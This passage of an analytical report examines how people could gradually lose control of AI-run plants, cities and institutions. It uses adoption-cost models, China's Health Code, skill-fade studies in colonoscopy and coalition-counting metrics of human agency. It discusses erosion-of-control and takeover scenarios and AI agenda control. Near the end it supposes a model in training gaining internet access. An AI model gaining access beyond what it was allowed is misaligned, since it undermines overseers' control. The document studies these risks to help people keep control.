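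## Why each step is taken: savings, costs, competition and crisis

If people lose control in stages, the most likely reason is that each step looked worthwhile to whoever paid for it. Early on, a plant manager can justify a live model because it gives warning of breakdowns. A year later, the manager can justify letting it act because nobody has time to carry out its advice. It is hard to see, though, why any city would order a Reconstructive Assemblage.

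### A rule for taking a step

Suppose an organisation takes a step when the savings exceed the cost of integration plus the losses it expects to bear itself:

S > K + pL

S is the savings, K is the cost of fitting the new system into the old plant, p is the chance of a serious failure, and L is the organisation's loss from that failure. The rule leaves out H, the harm to everyone else.

Take the steel plant when it is considering whether to let its twin act. The figures are assumptions, in millions of pounds over the system's life. Savings are 10 and integration costs 4. There is a 2 per cent chance of a failure that would cost the plant 100 and other people 400. The plant expects to gain

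10 − 4 − 0.02 × 100 = 4

Society as a whole, including the plant, expects to lose the same amount:

10 − 4 − 0.02 × (100 + 400) = −4

The managers have counted their own risk correctly. They would go ahead at any failure risk below 6 per cent, but society gains only if the risk is below 1.2 per cent. Experience may not reveal that the risk is too high for society. If the true risk were 2 per cent, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that 50 similar plants would all run for a full system life without a serious failure.

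*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies risks partly by whether the harm stays with those involved or falls on outsiders, which economists call an externality. It puts gradual loss of control in the first group. That makes sense if the whole of society takes part in adopting AI, but at the steel plant, four-fifths of the damage would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

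### When rivals adopt

A plant that stays as it is may lose customers to one that doesn't. If C is the cost of staying put, the plant takes the step when

S + C > K + pL

Suppose integration costs 12 instead of 4, so the plant would lose 4 from the step before counting any effect of competition. Suppose also that a plant that adopts takes 7 in business from a rival that does not. The table shows the result for one of two such plants.

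| | Rival stays put | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Plant stays put | 0 | −7 |
| Plant adopts | +3 | −4 |

Each plant is better off by 3 if it adopts, whatever its rival does, so both adopt, and each ends up 4 worse off than if neither had. Competition may lead the plants to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices, but the savings of 10 are still less than the costs of 14, which don't include the risk to outsiders.

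*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a different harm with a similar structure. Each firm cuts costs by replacing workers with AI, but the lost wages reduce the consumer spending that all firms depend on. The problem arises only under competition, because each firm ignores the demand it destroys for its rivals. Better AI makes the problem worse. The steel plant, by contrast, would impose its accident risk on outsiders even if it had no competitors.

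More reliable AI can also make human checks harder to justify. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites a 2025 finding by Bastani and Cachon that, as AI improves, it becomes prohibitively expensive to give people enough incentive to oversee it effectively. Part of the reason may be that each fault costs more to find as faults become rarer. If checking a command takes £1 worth of an inspector's time, finding a fault costs £50 on average when one command in 50 is faulty, and £5,000 when one in 5,000 is. A plant under pressure from rivals may then drop the checks, even if each remaining fault is as dangerous as before.

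### How each step makes the next one cheaper

Integration costs fall with each step because later steps reuse equipment from earlier ones. An Adaptive Monitor needs sensors, a live connection and a working model. Active Steering needs all three, plus a way to send commands and a set of limits on what those commands can do.

Suppose the monitor costs 8 and the additions for Active Steering cost 4. The plant buys the monitor expecting to save 9, but it saves only 3, a net loss of 5. Had the managers known this, they would have rejected the monitor alone. They would also have rejected the two steps together, which save 13 but cost 12 and carry expected losses of 2, a net loss of 1. But once the connection exists, letting the twin act costs only 4 more and brings a net gain of 4, as in the first example. A disappointing monitor can therefore lead to Active Steering in a plant that would have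 rejected both at the outset.

Shared standards, such as Anthropic's software layer for hardware, could lower the cost for newcomers too.

But cheaper integration alone does not lead an organisation to take every step, because savings and risks also change along the way. The easiest savings may come first, and a system with more authority can do more damage. If a failure at the next stage would cost the plant 400 instead of 100, the same 2 per cent risk means an expected loss of 8. A step that saves 10 and costs 4 to integrate then no longer pays.

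### Too many variables for people?

Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, argues that manual operation no longer works for the infrastructure that runs AI. Operators have to balance computing jobs, temperatures, power use, network traffic, the grid's carbon intensity and limits on water use, which affect one another. For example, moving a computing job can overload a cooling circuit and slow a whole rack of machines. Six variables form 15 pairs that could interact, and ten linked sites with six variables each form 1,770. Cruzes concludes that people cannot manage this reliably in real time. In the adoption rule, this means a high cost of keeping manual operation.

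This is a good argument for automation but a weaker one for AI agents, because fixed rules can also act faster than people. Cruzes compares the main weaknesses of each approach. People react slowly and get tired, while fixed rules fail in unusual cases. Agents that use digital twins can fail because the twin no longer matches the equipment or because the agents coordinate badly. Moving to agents therefore changes the kind of failure an operator faces, and may not reduce the expected loss.

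Cruzes's proposed design also keeps people involved. Agents suggest actions, another software layer checks whether the suggestions conflict, and a digital twin simulates them before they are carried out. If no combination satisfies every limit, a person decides which limit to relax. People would set the policy and settle the hardest conflicts, but they would no longer make the routine decisions.

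The comparison is qualitative and gives no figures for how many operators have made the change or what it cost them. Most industrial plants apparently have not yet had to use agents to handle complexity, since the digital twins that San and colleagues reviewed still relied mostly on fixed rules or PID control. Better evidence would include each plant's expected savings, integration costs and actual savings, and would also cover plants that decided against the change.

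### Which force matters where

Burr and colleagues name forces behind the transitions but do not measure them. The table combines their suggestions with the adoption rule. The main force listed for each transition is a judgement based on the available cases.

| Transition | Main push | Main resistance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool to Adaptive Monitor | Savings from early warning and better decisions | Integration cost | Some trials found better decisions, but they did not test whether savings covered the cost |
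| Adaptive Monitor to Active Steering | The effort of carrying out advice, then competition | The organisation's own expected losses | Google's cooling operators asked for the change to save effort, but there is little evidence that rivals forced it |
| Active Steering to Symbiotic | Each owner's separate savings | Common standards | Good evidence that systems interact, but little about why owners adopted them |
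| Symbiotic to Governor | A crisis or the failure of an institution | Organisational resistance and technical difficulty | One partial case, China's Health Code |
| Governor to Reconstructive Assemblage | Unclear | Technical difficulty | None from real deployments |

The rule fits the first two transitions best, because one organisation makes the decision, pays for it and receives the savings. At the third, each owner applies the rule separately and nobody chooses the combined result. Burr and colleagues give the example of self-driving fleets, where competition encourages distributed agency and standards limit it. Each new fleet can also change the savings and risks of the fleets already on the road.

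The buyer of a Governor would probably be a government, which might gain public approval or the end of an emergency. Those benefits are hard to compare with the cost of software. The rule is even harder to apply to the last transition, which has no plausible buyer.

### The crisis shortcut and China's Health Code

A crisis could take an organisation past several of these decisions at once. Burr and colleagues suggest that emergency conditions, urgent regulation, concentrated investment and centralised decisions could move a system straight from Tool to Governor:

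⟨E, L, S⟩ → ⟨I, C, A⟩

They contrast this with stable conditions, in which ordinary research, scattered funding and a culture of exploration lead from Tool to Voyager. Stable conditions therefore don't guarantee human control, because a Voyager can change its own categories and act on them.

The adoption rule suggests why a crisis might have this effect. Suppose a two-month safety review would reduce expected losses by 20. If each month of delay causes losses of 2, the review is worthwhile because the delay causes losses of only 4. If an emergency raises the losses from delay to 15 a month, they total 30, and a government that follows the rule skips the review.

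China's Health Code offers a partial test, although it modelled people's infection risk rather than a machine or a road. Liu's *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (2021) reports that the first versions appeared on 9 February 2020 and that almost every Chinese city had one by the end of March. According to *COVID-19 and Health Code*, the system covered more than 300 cities and at least 900 million users. Integration was relatively cheap because the code could run on WeChat and Alipay, apps that people already used for messages and payments.

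China's health code software combined personal details, symptoms, travel and contacts into a green, yellow or red code. Staff at the entrances to shops, offices and housing estates let in people with green codes and stopped everyone else. A red code meant 14 days of isolation, according to *Regulating China's health code system to prepare for future pandemics* (Shen and Wang, 2023).

The system was close to a Governor in one respect, because its categories helped create the reality they described. Once given a red code, a person could not enter a supermarket. Cities also changed their physical layout to suit the system. Liu interviewed a community worker who had to put up iron fences around an open housing estate to create entrances where staff could check codes. Some residents broke the fences or jumped over them.

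However, no single software agent was in charge of the Health Code. City, provincial and national systems existed side by side, and people had to enforce their results. If officials fixed the rules for each colour, the system was closer to ⟨E, C, S⟩, which is not on the six-stage path.

Officials could also misuse the health codes. Shen and Wang report that in June 2022, 1,317 customers of rural banks received red codes that prevented them from withdrawing their money. Some were in Zhengzhou, but 871 were elsewhere, and their codes turned red when they scanned a location code that somebody had sent them. The authorities had gained a new way to control where the customers could go. "Human control" on the six-stage path does not distinguish between the authorities and the people they govern, but a crisis can reduce the people's control by increasing that of the authorities.

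The emergency lasted almost three years. In late November 2022 the central government began to relax its rules, and soon people could enter shops and travel between cities without a green code. A separate code that recorded travel history went offline on 13 December. Some local governments kept their health codes for other services, such as medical appointments and bus travel.

The case is evidence that a crisis can produce something like constitutive coupling within weeks, but not that a crisis leads to an autonomous Governor. China's government had unusual power over apps and housing estates, so another country in the same emergency might not have been able to move as fast.

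### When nearly everyone follows the incentives

The adoption rule applies to one organisation at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if almost every organisation replaced people with AI. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, for instance, which gives it a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them. If AI provides the revenue and the security, that reason weakens. The paper compares such a state to those that live on oil income and depend less on their citizens.

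Several of the incentives they describe fit the adoption rule. Competition increases the disadvantage of not adopting AI. Employers must follow wage and safety rules when they hire people but face few equivalent costs when they use AI, which makes replacing people cheaper. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, so that people get worse at the work before machines are ready to do it.

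This loss of control differs from the one on the six-stage path. A city's residents could lose influence because the city no longer needed their work or taxes, even if every AI system still had a working off switch. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this can happen even when all the systems do exactly what their operators ask.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice they are losing influence and still fail to stop it, because a loss in one area weakens their defences in others. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of their profits on changing laws and public opinion. If a state responds by taxing those companies and supporting the people they replaced, those people come to depend on the state while the state depends less on them.

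The mechanism is plausible, and the tobacco industry did use its profits in a long campaign to influence laws and attitudes. But neither tobacco nor oil made most human work unnecessary, so these examples support parts of the argument but not its conclusion that the loss of human control would be global and permanent.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process, which it calls "erosion of control". AI first writes emails, then runs complex projects, and eventually runs supply chains that no person could manage. Because AI sets the pace, organisations need more AI to keep up. In the end, switching it off would be as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. Each decision seems sensible because it saves time or money.

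Armed forces that don't take the next step may be defeated, and that risk can outweigh almost any expected loss from a system failure. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that armies could become unable to do without automated defences, but they also call AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength. They recommend care in connecting AI to military command, so the two claims don't conflict, but their position shows that people who see the danger clearly can still have good reasons to go further.

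A gradual loss of control can also end suddenly. Chin's precedent is the 2010 flash crash, when the market fell within minutes after traders had spent years adopting high-speed automated trading.

### Backlash and collective choice

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual loss of control include only feedback that strengthens the trend. Jedlička mainly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' account and a 2025 scenario by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both treat people as mostly passive while their influence disappears.

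History gives reasons to expect more resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. Jedlička expects people whose income depends on AI to organise in its defence, which could lead to open conflict. The outcome could also differ between countries, because institutions such as labour law and social security affect how people experience the same technology.

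Expectations about AI can change events before the technology does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development. A warning that control will be lost is then a performative prediction, meaning that it affects the outcome it predicts, and it may help prevent that loss.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who may underestimate restraining feedback but don't overlook it. They consider whether states, markets and culture could hold one another in check, and they explain why they expect those checks to weaken. They also argue that AI-run surveillance and security forces could stop protests early. The historical cases don't settle the matter, because they show that people resist but not that they succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking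 were often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

Jedlička's objection is not aimed at Burr and colleagues and applies less to them. Their notation includes resisting forces, which they call friction. They describe transitions as contested between groups with different interests and say people can still choose which configurations to pursue, though powerful interests may get in the way.

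However, friction differs from restraining feedback, which grows with each step. Suppose each step brings a gain of 6 before resistance is subtracted. If resistance is always 4, every step goes ahead. If it starts at 4 and rises by 3 after each step, because more people have lost jobs or seen accidents, the first step goes ahead and the second does not. But if falling integration costs also raise the gain by 3 each time, resistance never catches up. The outcome depends on whether resistance grows faster than the gain, and neither the taxonomy nor Jedlička's paper offers a way to measure that.

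The friction terms could represent such a backlash if they changed with the number of steps already taken and the harm people had seen. As written, each term applies to only one arrow, and no arrow on the six-stage path leads back to an earlier stage.

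## Where the steps become hard to undo

An organisation can have a working off switch and still be unable to return to an earlier stage of the path. At the steel plant, an operator can stop the twin with one button, and the button works as well in the tenth year as in the first. But to go back, the plant also has to cast steel without the twin, and it can lose that ability in the meantime.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for humanity as a whole. It treats people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. It uses one number for how much influence people have at a given time and another for the probability that they keep or regain it, and the two can differ widely. For example, if software makes every decision at a plant but the operators run the line by hand every Friday, they have little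 influence today but a good chance of regaining it.

### What a return requires

To do without a system, an organisation needs five things:

- **Skilled people** who can do the work unaided and are available when the system stops.
- **Fallback equipment** that still works, such as hand controls for the withdrawal drive.
- **Independent data** about the process, from a source other than the system itself.
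- **Legal authority** to end the arrangement and to use the older method.
- **Time** to take over before serious harm occurs.

The lack of any one of them can prevent a return. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being there when needed, the plant would have all five only 59 per cent of the time.

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and disabled equipment that the control rooms needed to operate substations remotely. As Lee, Assante and Conway describe in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation, sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand.

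The fallback worked because the companies still had crews who could operate the breakers on site. They also had time, since most customers can survive a few hours without power. A steel mould about to overflow allows no such delay. Manual operation was a poor substitute for the normal system, however. The US government's alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) reported that the companies were still working under constraints two months later. The attack involved no AI, but if an AI controller failed, a grid company would also need people who can work without it.

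The colours in Burr and colleagues' diagram of the six-stage path run from green to red, partly to show that reversibility falls along the path. The table checks each transition against the five requirements. Its entries are inferred from the definitions and the cases already described.

| Transition to reverse | What probably remains | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool to Adaptive Monitor | Staff who make the decisions, their equipment and their authority | Independent data, if nobody has kept measuring in other ways |
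| Adaptive Monitor to Active Steering | The owner's authority and, if maintained, the older controls | Practised operators, and time for them to take over |
| Active Steering to Symbiotic | Each owner's power to withdraw one system | Authority over all the systems together |
| Symbiotic to Governor | The roads, machines and other physical equipment | Rules, contracts and data that don't rely on the Governor's categories |
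| Governor to Reconstructive Assemblage | Any measures that the systems could not rewrite | Probably all five |

Reversing the second transition depends mainly on maintaining the older controls, such as the backup rules for Google's cooling system. In the third, withdrawing one system barely changes the joint result, as with withdrawing one car from a network of 10,000 chargers. Reversing this transition completely might require an authority that never existed, since nobody decided to create the combined system.

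A city would also find it hard to abandon a Governor because the previous stage is a group of systems that interfere with one another, which may be why the city installed the Governor. Officials would probably prefer to go back further, to staff who consult a live model and set the signals themselves, but people in the city have gone longest without using those skills.

Moving slowly does not necessarily help people keep control. Burr and colleagues point out that gradual transitions give people time to learn and adjust, but may also let systems develop beyond human control. A slow transition also gives people's old skills more time to fade.

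### A theory without memory

In the basic version of performative prediction, the model in use, θ, completely determines the data distribution, D(θ). If a city replaces model θ₁ with θ₂ and later restores θ₁, the distribution immediately returns to D(θ₁). Suppose θ₂ was a flood map that led people to build houses on an empty field. Under this theory, the field would be empty again as soon as the city restored the old map, though in reality the houses would still be there.

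The theory has no memory, so it cannot represent an irreversible step, however strongly the model influences the world. Performative stability, the state in which retraining leaves a model unchanged, doesn't add that memory. It describes whether an organisation has a reason to change its model, not whether the world would recover if it did.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, added a memory. In their version, the data in each round depend on the model in use and on the data from the round before:

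dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

Tr is the transition map, a fixed rule that turns the old data and the current model into the new data. In one of their examples, a share δ of the population responds to the current model each round and the rest stays as it was:

dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ)

When δ is 1, everyone responds at once, as in the basic theory. Suppose δ is 0.2 and each round lasts a month. A new navigation app has raised the share of drivers on a back road from 30 to 60 per cent, and the city restores the old app. In the basic theory, the share drops to 30 per cent immediately. With memory, it is 54 per cent after one month, about 42 per cent after four and just under 33 per cent after eleven. An official who judged the reversal after a month might conclude that it had failed.

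Memory can also prevent retraining from settling. Brown and colleagues give an example in which each new outcome equals 1 plus ε times the last outcome plus ε times the forecast. The forecaster always predicts that the next outcome will equal the latest one. If ε is 0.6, each change in the forecast is 1.2 times as large as the one before, so the forecasts never settle. Without the term for the last outcome, each change would be 0.6 times as large as the one before, and the forecasts would converge.

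Yet this is still reversible. Brown and colleagues concentrate on cases where the influence of the past shrinks every round. They prove that if the city then keeps any one model in use, the data always approach the same final state, whatever happened earlier. So if the city waits long enough, the back road returns as close to 30 per cent as anyone likes.

A change can be permanent only if the same old model can lead to more than one final state. Suppose the steel plant has ten operators, and at least four must be able to run the caster by hand to train the others. If the plant switches off the twin while five can still run the caster by hand, they train the rest and the number returns to ten. If only three can, they cannot train replacements, and the number falls to zero as they retire. The software is the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on the plant's history.

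MIT describes an economic model with a threshold of this kind. Accurate AI agents give people less reason to learn for themselves, but that learning also maintains the knowledge everyone shares. Moderately accurate agents can leave society better off, but when agents are very accurate, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. The model shows how a tipping point could arise, but it isn't evidence that any real community is near one.

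Whether the steel plant's loss is permanent also depends on other plants. If they still employ people who can cast by hand, it can hire a few of them as teachers. The plant loses that option if competition has pushed every plant to take the same step.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) allow the data to depend in any way on the whole history of models, so permanent losses are possible. They prove that many common learning methods still produce a stable sequence of models, meaning that, on average over time, no single fixed model would have been noticeably better at predicting the data that actually arose.

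This guarantee does not protect against an irreversible mistake, because it compares models only on the history that occurred, not on what would have happened after a different choice. After a plant's last skilled operator retires, software could predict the plant's behaviour perfectly, and so satisfy the guarantee, even though nobody could run the plant without the software.

### How quickly skills fade

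The following toy case shows how a plant could lose its way back without noticing. Suppose the operators' ability to run the caster by hand starts at 100 and falls by 10 per cent a year, and they need at least 50 to take over safely. After n years, their skill is

100 × 0.9ⁿ

That gives 53.1 after six years and 47.8 after seven, so they cross the limit during the seventh year. Nothing else has to change that year. The plant can go on making the same steel, and the off switch can still stop the twin.

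The limit comes much sooner if operators also leave. If a tenth of the trained operators leave each year and the plant doesn't replace them, the group's total capacity falls by 19 per cent a year and drops below half in the fourth year.

Actual skills may not fade at a steady rate, or at all. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent evidence that AI can cause them to fade. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software for spotting polyps, which are growths in the bowel, and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

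The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal differences or other trends could still explain it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical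 AI, also advised caution about blaming AI alone. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or paid less attention. After the software arrived, they still performed 47 per cent of the colonoscopies in the study without it, so they were still practising, and three months is a short time to forget decades of experience. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. The difference between the two would matter greatly in a plant, because operators might recover their attention within days but need months to relearn a skill.

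A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
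|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the removal differed significantly from its results before. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of that gain remained once the software was removed. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so their results are less certain.

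The Polish and Norwegian findings conflict less than they appear to, because both are compatible with a modest loss. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, and the Polish interval includes a fall of less than two. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, describes that study's results as reassuring. This evidence does not support a general rule that people lose their skills when they work with AI. But it does give organisations a reason to test their own staff, because neither long experience nor regular practice guarantees that people will maintain their performance.

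All these doctors also kept doing colonoscopies, with the software assisting them. Operators under Active Steering may go months without controlling the line. Their skills could fade much faster, but the colonoscopy studies cannot show how much faster.

### When waiting is worth the cost

An organisation can gain by delaying a step that is hard to reverse, even when the step looks profitable today, because it can use what it learns before it commits. Economists call this gain option value.

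Suppose the steel plant is deciding whether to remove its manual controls. There is an 80 per cent chance that the twin is sound, in which case removal gains the plant 20 million pounds over the system's life. If the twin has a hidden flaw, removal costs 40 million. Removing the controls now has an expected value, in millions, of

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8

Now suppose that one more year of operation would reveal any flaw. Waiting costs 2 million in lost savings, but the plant can then remove the controls only if the twin is sound:

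0.8 × (20 − 2) = 14.4

The option to wait is therefore worth 6.4 million. A manager who asked only whether removal was profitable would miss this value, because 8 million is already a good return.

Removing the controls now can be the better choice if the plant can undo the step cheaply. If it could reinstall them as soon as it found a flaw, and lost only 3 million overall, removal would be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 3 = 15.4 million, which is more than waiting is worth. Option value therefore supports caution about steps that are hard to undo, not about automation in general. A city can try new signal timings quickly because it can restore the old ones, but it should take longer to decide whether to sell the land where it once had a control centre.

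Waiting is also worthwhile only if the organisation learns something from it. If a year of normal operation revealed nothing about the flaw, the plant would face the same risk and would lose 2 million in savings if the twin was sound, which would lower the expected value to 6.4 million. A year that included some of the rare conditions in which the flaw mattered would be far more useful than a quiet one.

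An organisation can also lose the option while it believes it is only postponing the decision. Suppose the plant keeps its manual controls for seven years but never uses them. On the toy case's figures, the operators can no longer take over safely by the end of that period, so the plant has paid to keep equipment that nobody can use safely.

### Counting who can still decide

Legal authority can also disappear gradually as AI systems take over more decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, by Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of the American research organisation RAND, tracks this change using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. It models decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a matter if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left.

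Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- **The distribution of decisive coalitions:** which groups have the power to decide.
- **The size of minimal coalitions:** how many members it takes to decide.
- **The composition of minimal coalitions:** how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. People can lose their place in decisions (disenfranchisement), AI systems can gain a place in them (AI enfranchisement), or an AI can control the agenda by choosing which options people see.

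Suppose a committee of five decides by majority, and AI members replace the human ones one at a time. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Each replacement removes a person and adds an AI, so it combines disenfranchisement with AI enfranchisement.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
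| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A minimal coalition always has three members, and each seat always belongs to six of the ten possible coalitions. As AI members replace people, only the makeup of these coalitions changes, and the first replacement has the largest effect. It reduces the number of coalitions in which people can decide alone from ten to four.

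With two AI members, the three people can still vote to restore the old committee, but only if they all agree. With three AI members, the people need at least one AI's vote. If the AI members are copies of the same model and always vote together, even two of them need only one person's vote to win. These counts matter less if AI members have to follow instructions from people outside the committee, because those people hold the real power.

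Agenda control doesn't show up in the table. Suppose all five members are human, but an AI reduces 20 possible budgets to three before they meet. They still have ten all-human minimal coalitions, but none can choose any of the other 17 budgets. An auditor who checked only the committee's membership would find no problem, so the auditor would also have to check which options each coalition could choose. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people wouldn't know what the AI had left out.

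The formal end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A committee of five AI members that decides by majority has not reached this state, because any of ten different groups of three can win a vote. It would reach it if three members used their majority to adopt a rule that every decision required the agreement of those three and nobody else. A human dictator would also fit this description, so a single decisive coalition shows that power has become concentrated, but whether people have lost that power depends on who is in the coalition.

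Gafni (2025) studied the related problem of a group voting on whether to replace its own voting rule. A rule is self-maintaining if the group, voting under that rule, would never replace it with another. In one case Gafni analysed, where voters' preferences are independent and unbiased and ties can break in any way, only a dictatorship is self-maintaining. This gives a formal reason why a group could vote to concentrate power and then be unable to reverse that decision by voting. The result depends on its assumptions about voters, and real committees also face courts, elections and protests.

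Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive and complicated. Counting coalitions accounts for only the first reason. A committee of five people could have full authority to end an automated system and still be unable to run the city without it. Moon and Boudreaux therefore also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, including whether they still have the expertise and institutional knowledge it requires.

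RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decisions. The warning signs he suggests include how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. He also warns that there may be no clear moment when people lose control.

### Taking back a system's freedom

In both of the following hypothetical cases, a visible incident leads people to take back some of a system's freedom. The cases show what makes such a reversal practical, though neither involves a digital twin.

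Suppose several driverless taxis enter a closed construction zone on a motorway, and the regulator bars them from motorways. The company keeps its cars running on city streets.

The regulator has the legal authority to act, and the company can withdraw from one type of road without shutting down its whole service. Passengers can still drive themselves or ride with a human driver, but that may not be safer. If the driverless cars have fewer injury crashes on motorways than human drivers do, the regulator has to weigh the extra injuries from the ban against the danger of cars that ignore a closure.

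Suppose an AI developer discovers that a model in training has gained access to the internet. The developer pauses training, then resumes it without a live connection.

This developer is well placed to make the change. It controls both the model and the computers the model runs on, so it doesn't need agreement from other owners. The affected work is internal, so no hospital or power grid depends on it day to day. The developer can still train its models without the connection, though less conveniently.

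The regulator and the developer also have a specific incident to respond to, whereas a plant whose operators are slowly losing their skills may never have one. Both act while people still use the alternative every day. The regulator would find it much harder to impose the same ban if most commuters had sold their cars and few people still drove for a living.

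## Ways to gain the benefits and keep control

An organisation can use a system that learns, acts or invents new categories without letting it do all three over a live connection. Burr and colleagues outline three alternatives to the six-stage path, and each keeps at least one scale at its lowest level.

| Path | Sequence | Push and resistance at the first move | One further change leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
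| Controlled evolution | ⟨E, L, S⟩ → ⟨E, L, A⟩ → ⟨E, L, R⟩ | Research; aversion to risk | Adaptive Monitor, if the middle stage gets a live connection |
| Distributed static | ⟨E, L, S⟩ → ⟨D, L, S⟩ → ⟨D, T, S⟩ | Competition; standards | Symbiotic, if the models at the last stage start to learn |
| Periodic coupling | ⟨E, L, S⟩ → ⟨I, L, S⟩ → ⟨I, L, A⟩ | Autonomy; safety | Active Steering, if the last stage gets a live connection |

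The last column is an inference from the triples. Every alternative comes within one change of a later stage on the six-stage path. Burr and colleagues name forces only for the first move on each path, because later moves often follow from institutional momentum. The same momentum could carry a system off an alternative path, so an organisation that chooses one also needs a way to keep the system on it.

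### New categories under human review

The path of controlled evolution ends at the Worldbuilder, whose new categories take effect only when an outside agent accepts them. If that agent is a person, this path protects people's ability to decide, intervene in time and understand the system.

Human review delays the use of new categories. In the imagined materials laboratory, the chemists needed five days to review a new way of sorting samples. The laboratory can keep working with its old categories in the meantime, so the delay matters little at four proposals a year. At 40 a year, the reviews would take 200 working days. The chemists would be tempted to approve proposals after a quick reading, especially if a rival skipped the reviews. A limit on the number of proposals might then protect control better than a stricter approval form.

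SAGA, the research system that revises its own scientific objectives, works roughly this way when scientists help to choose the objectives.

### Many agents with fixed rules

The distributed static path mainly protects people's understanding of the models. Engineers can inspect each model, and last year's test results still apply to it. They can also reinstall a known version if something goes wrong. But the models don't keep learning, which is the most likely reason for leaving this path. A fleet operator whose fixed model falls behind a competitor's learning model will want to let its own model learn.

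Networks of vehicles that warn one another by radio are a partial example. Burr and colleagues cite a survey of this technology by Xia and colleagues, which describes emergency broadcasting protocols that are each reasonable alone but can have unpredictable effects together. Fixed parts can still interact badly, as in the traffic jam that had no obstruction. The path's last move tightens the coupling, which makes bad interactions more likely. A city could avoid some of this risk by stopping one stage earlier, at ⟨D, L, S⟩.

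Another remedy is to limit how the systems affect one another. Burr and colleagues suggest "interaction protocols", shared rules for how separate digital twins communicate and coordinate. Dawkins and Kitchin (2025), in *Urban digital twins*, propose that several twins manage different parts of a city and make local decisions within agreed thresholds.

Suppose a power network has 40 megawatts to spare for charging cars, and four districts each have a charging twin. If each district has a hard limit of 10 megawatts, no combination of decisions can overload the network, and nobody has to predict how the twins will interact. The limit wastes some capacity. If one district needs 14 megawatts while the other three use 3 each, total demand is only 23 megawatts, but some cars in the first district still have to wait.

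Such limits depend on common standards, which the path's notation lists as a force of resistance. A government that weakened these standards to speed up adoption could therefore remove the main protection against bad interactions.

### Agents that act at intervals

Periodic coupling lets software make decisions but connects it only loosely to the physical system. It mainly protects people's ability to intervene in time. Burr and colleagues suggest it for healthcare, where autonomy can be useful but tight coupling is risky.

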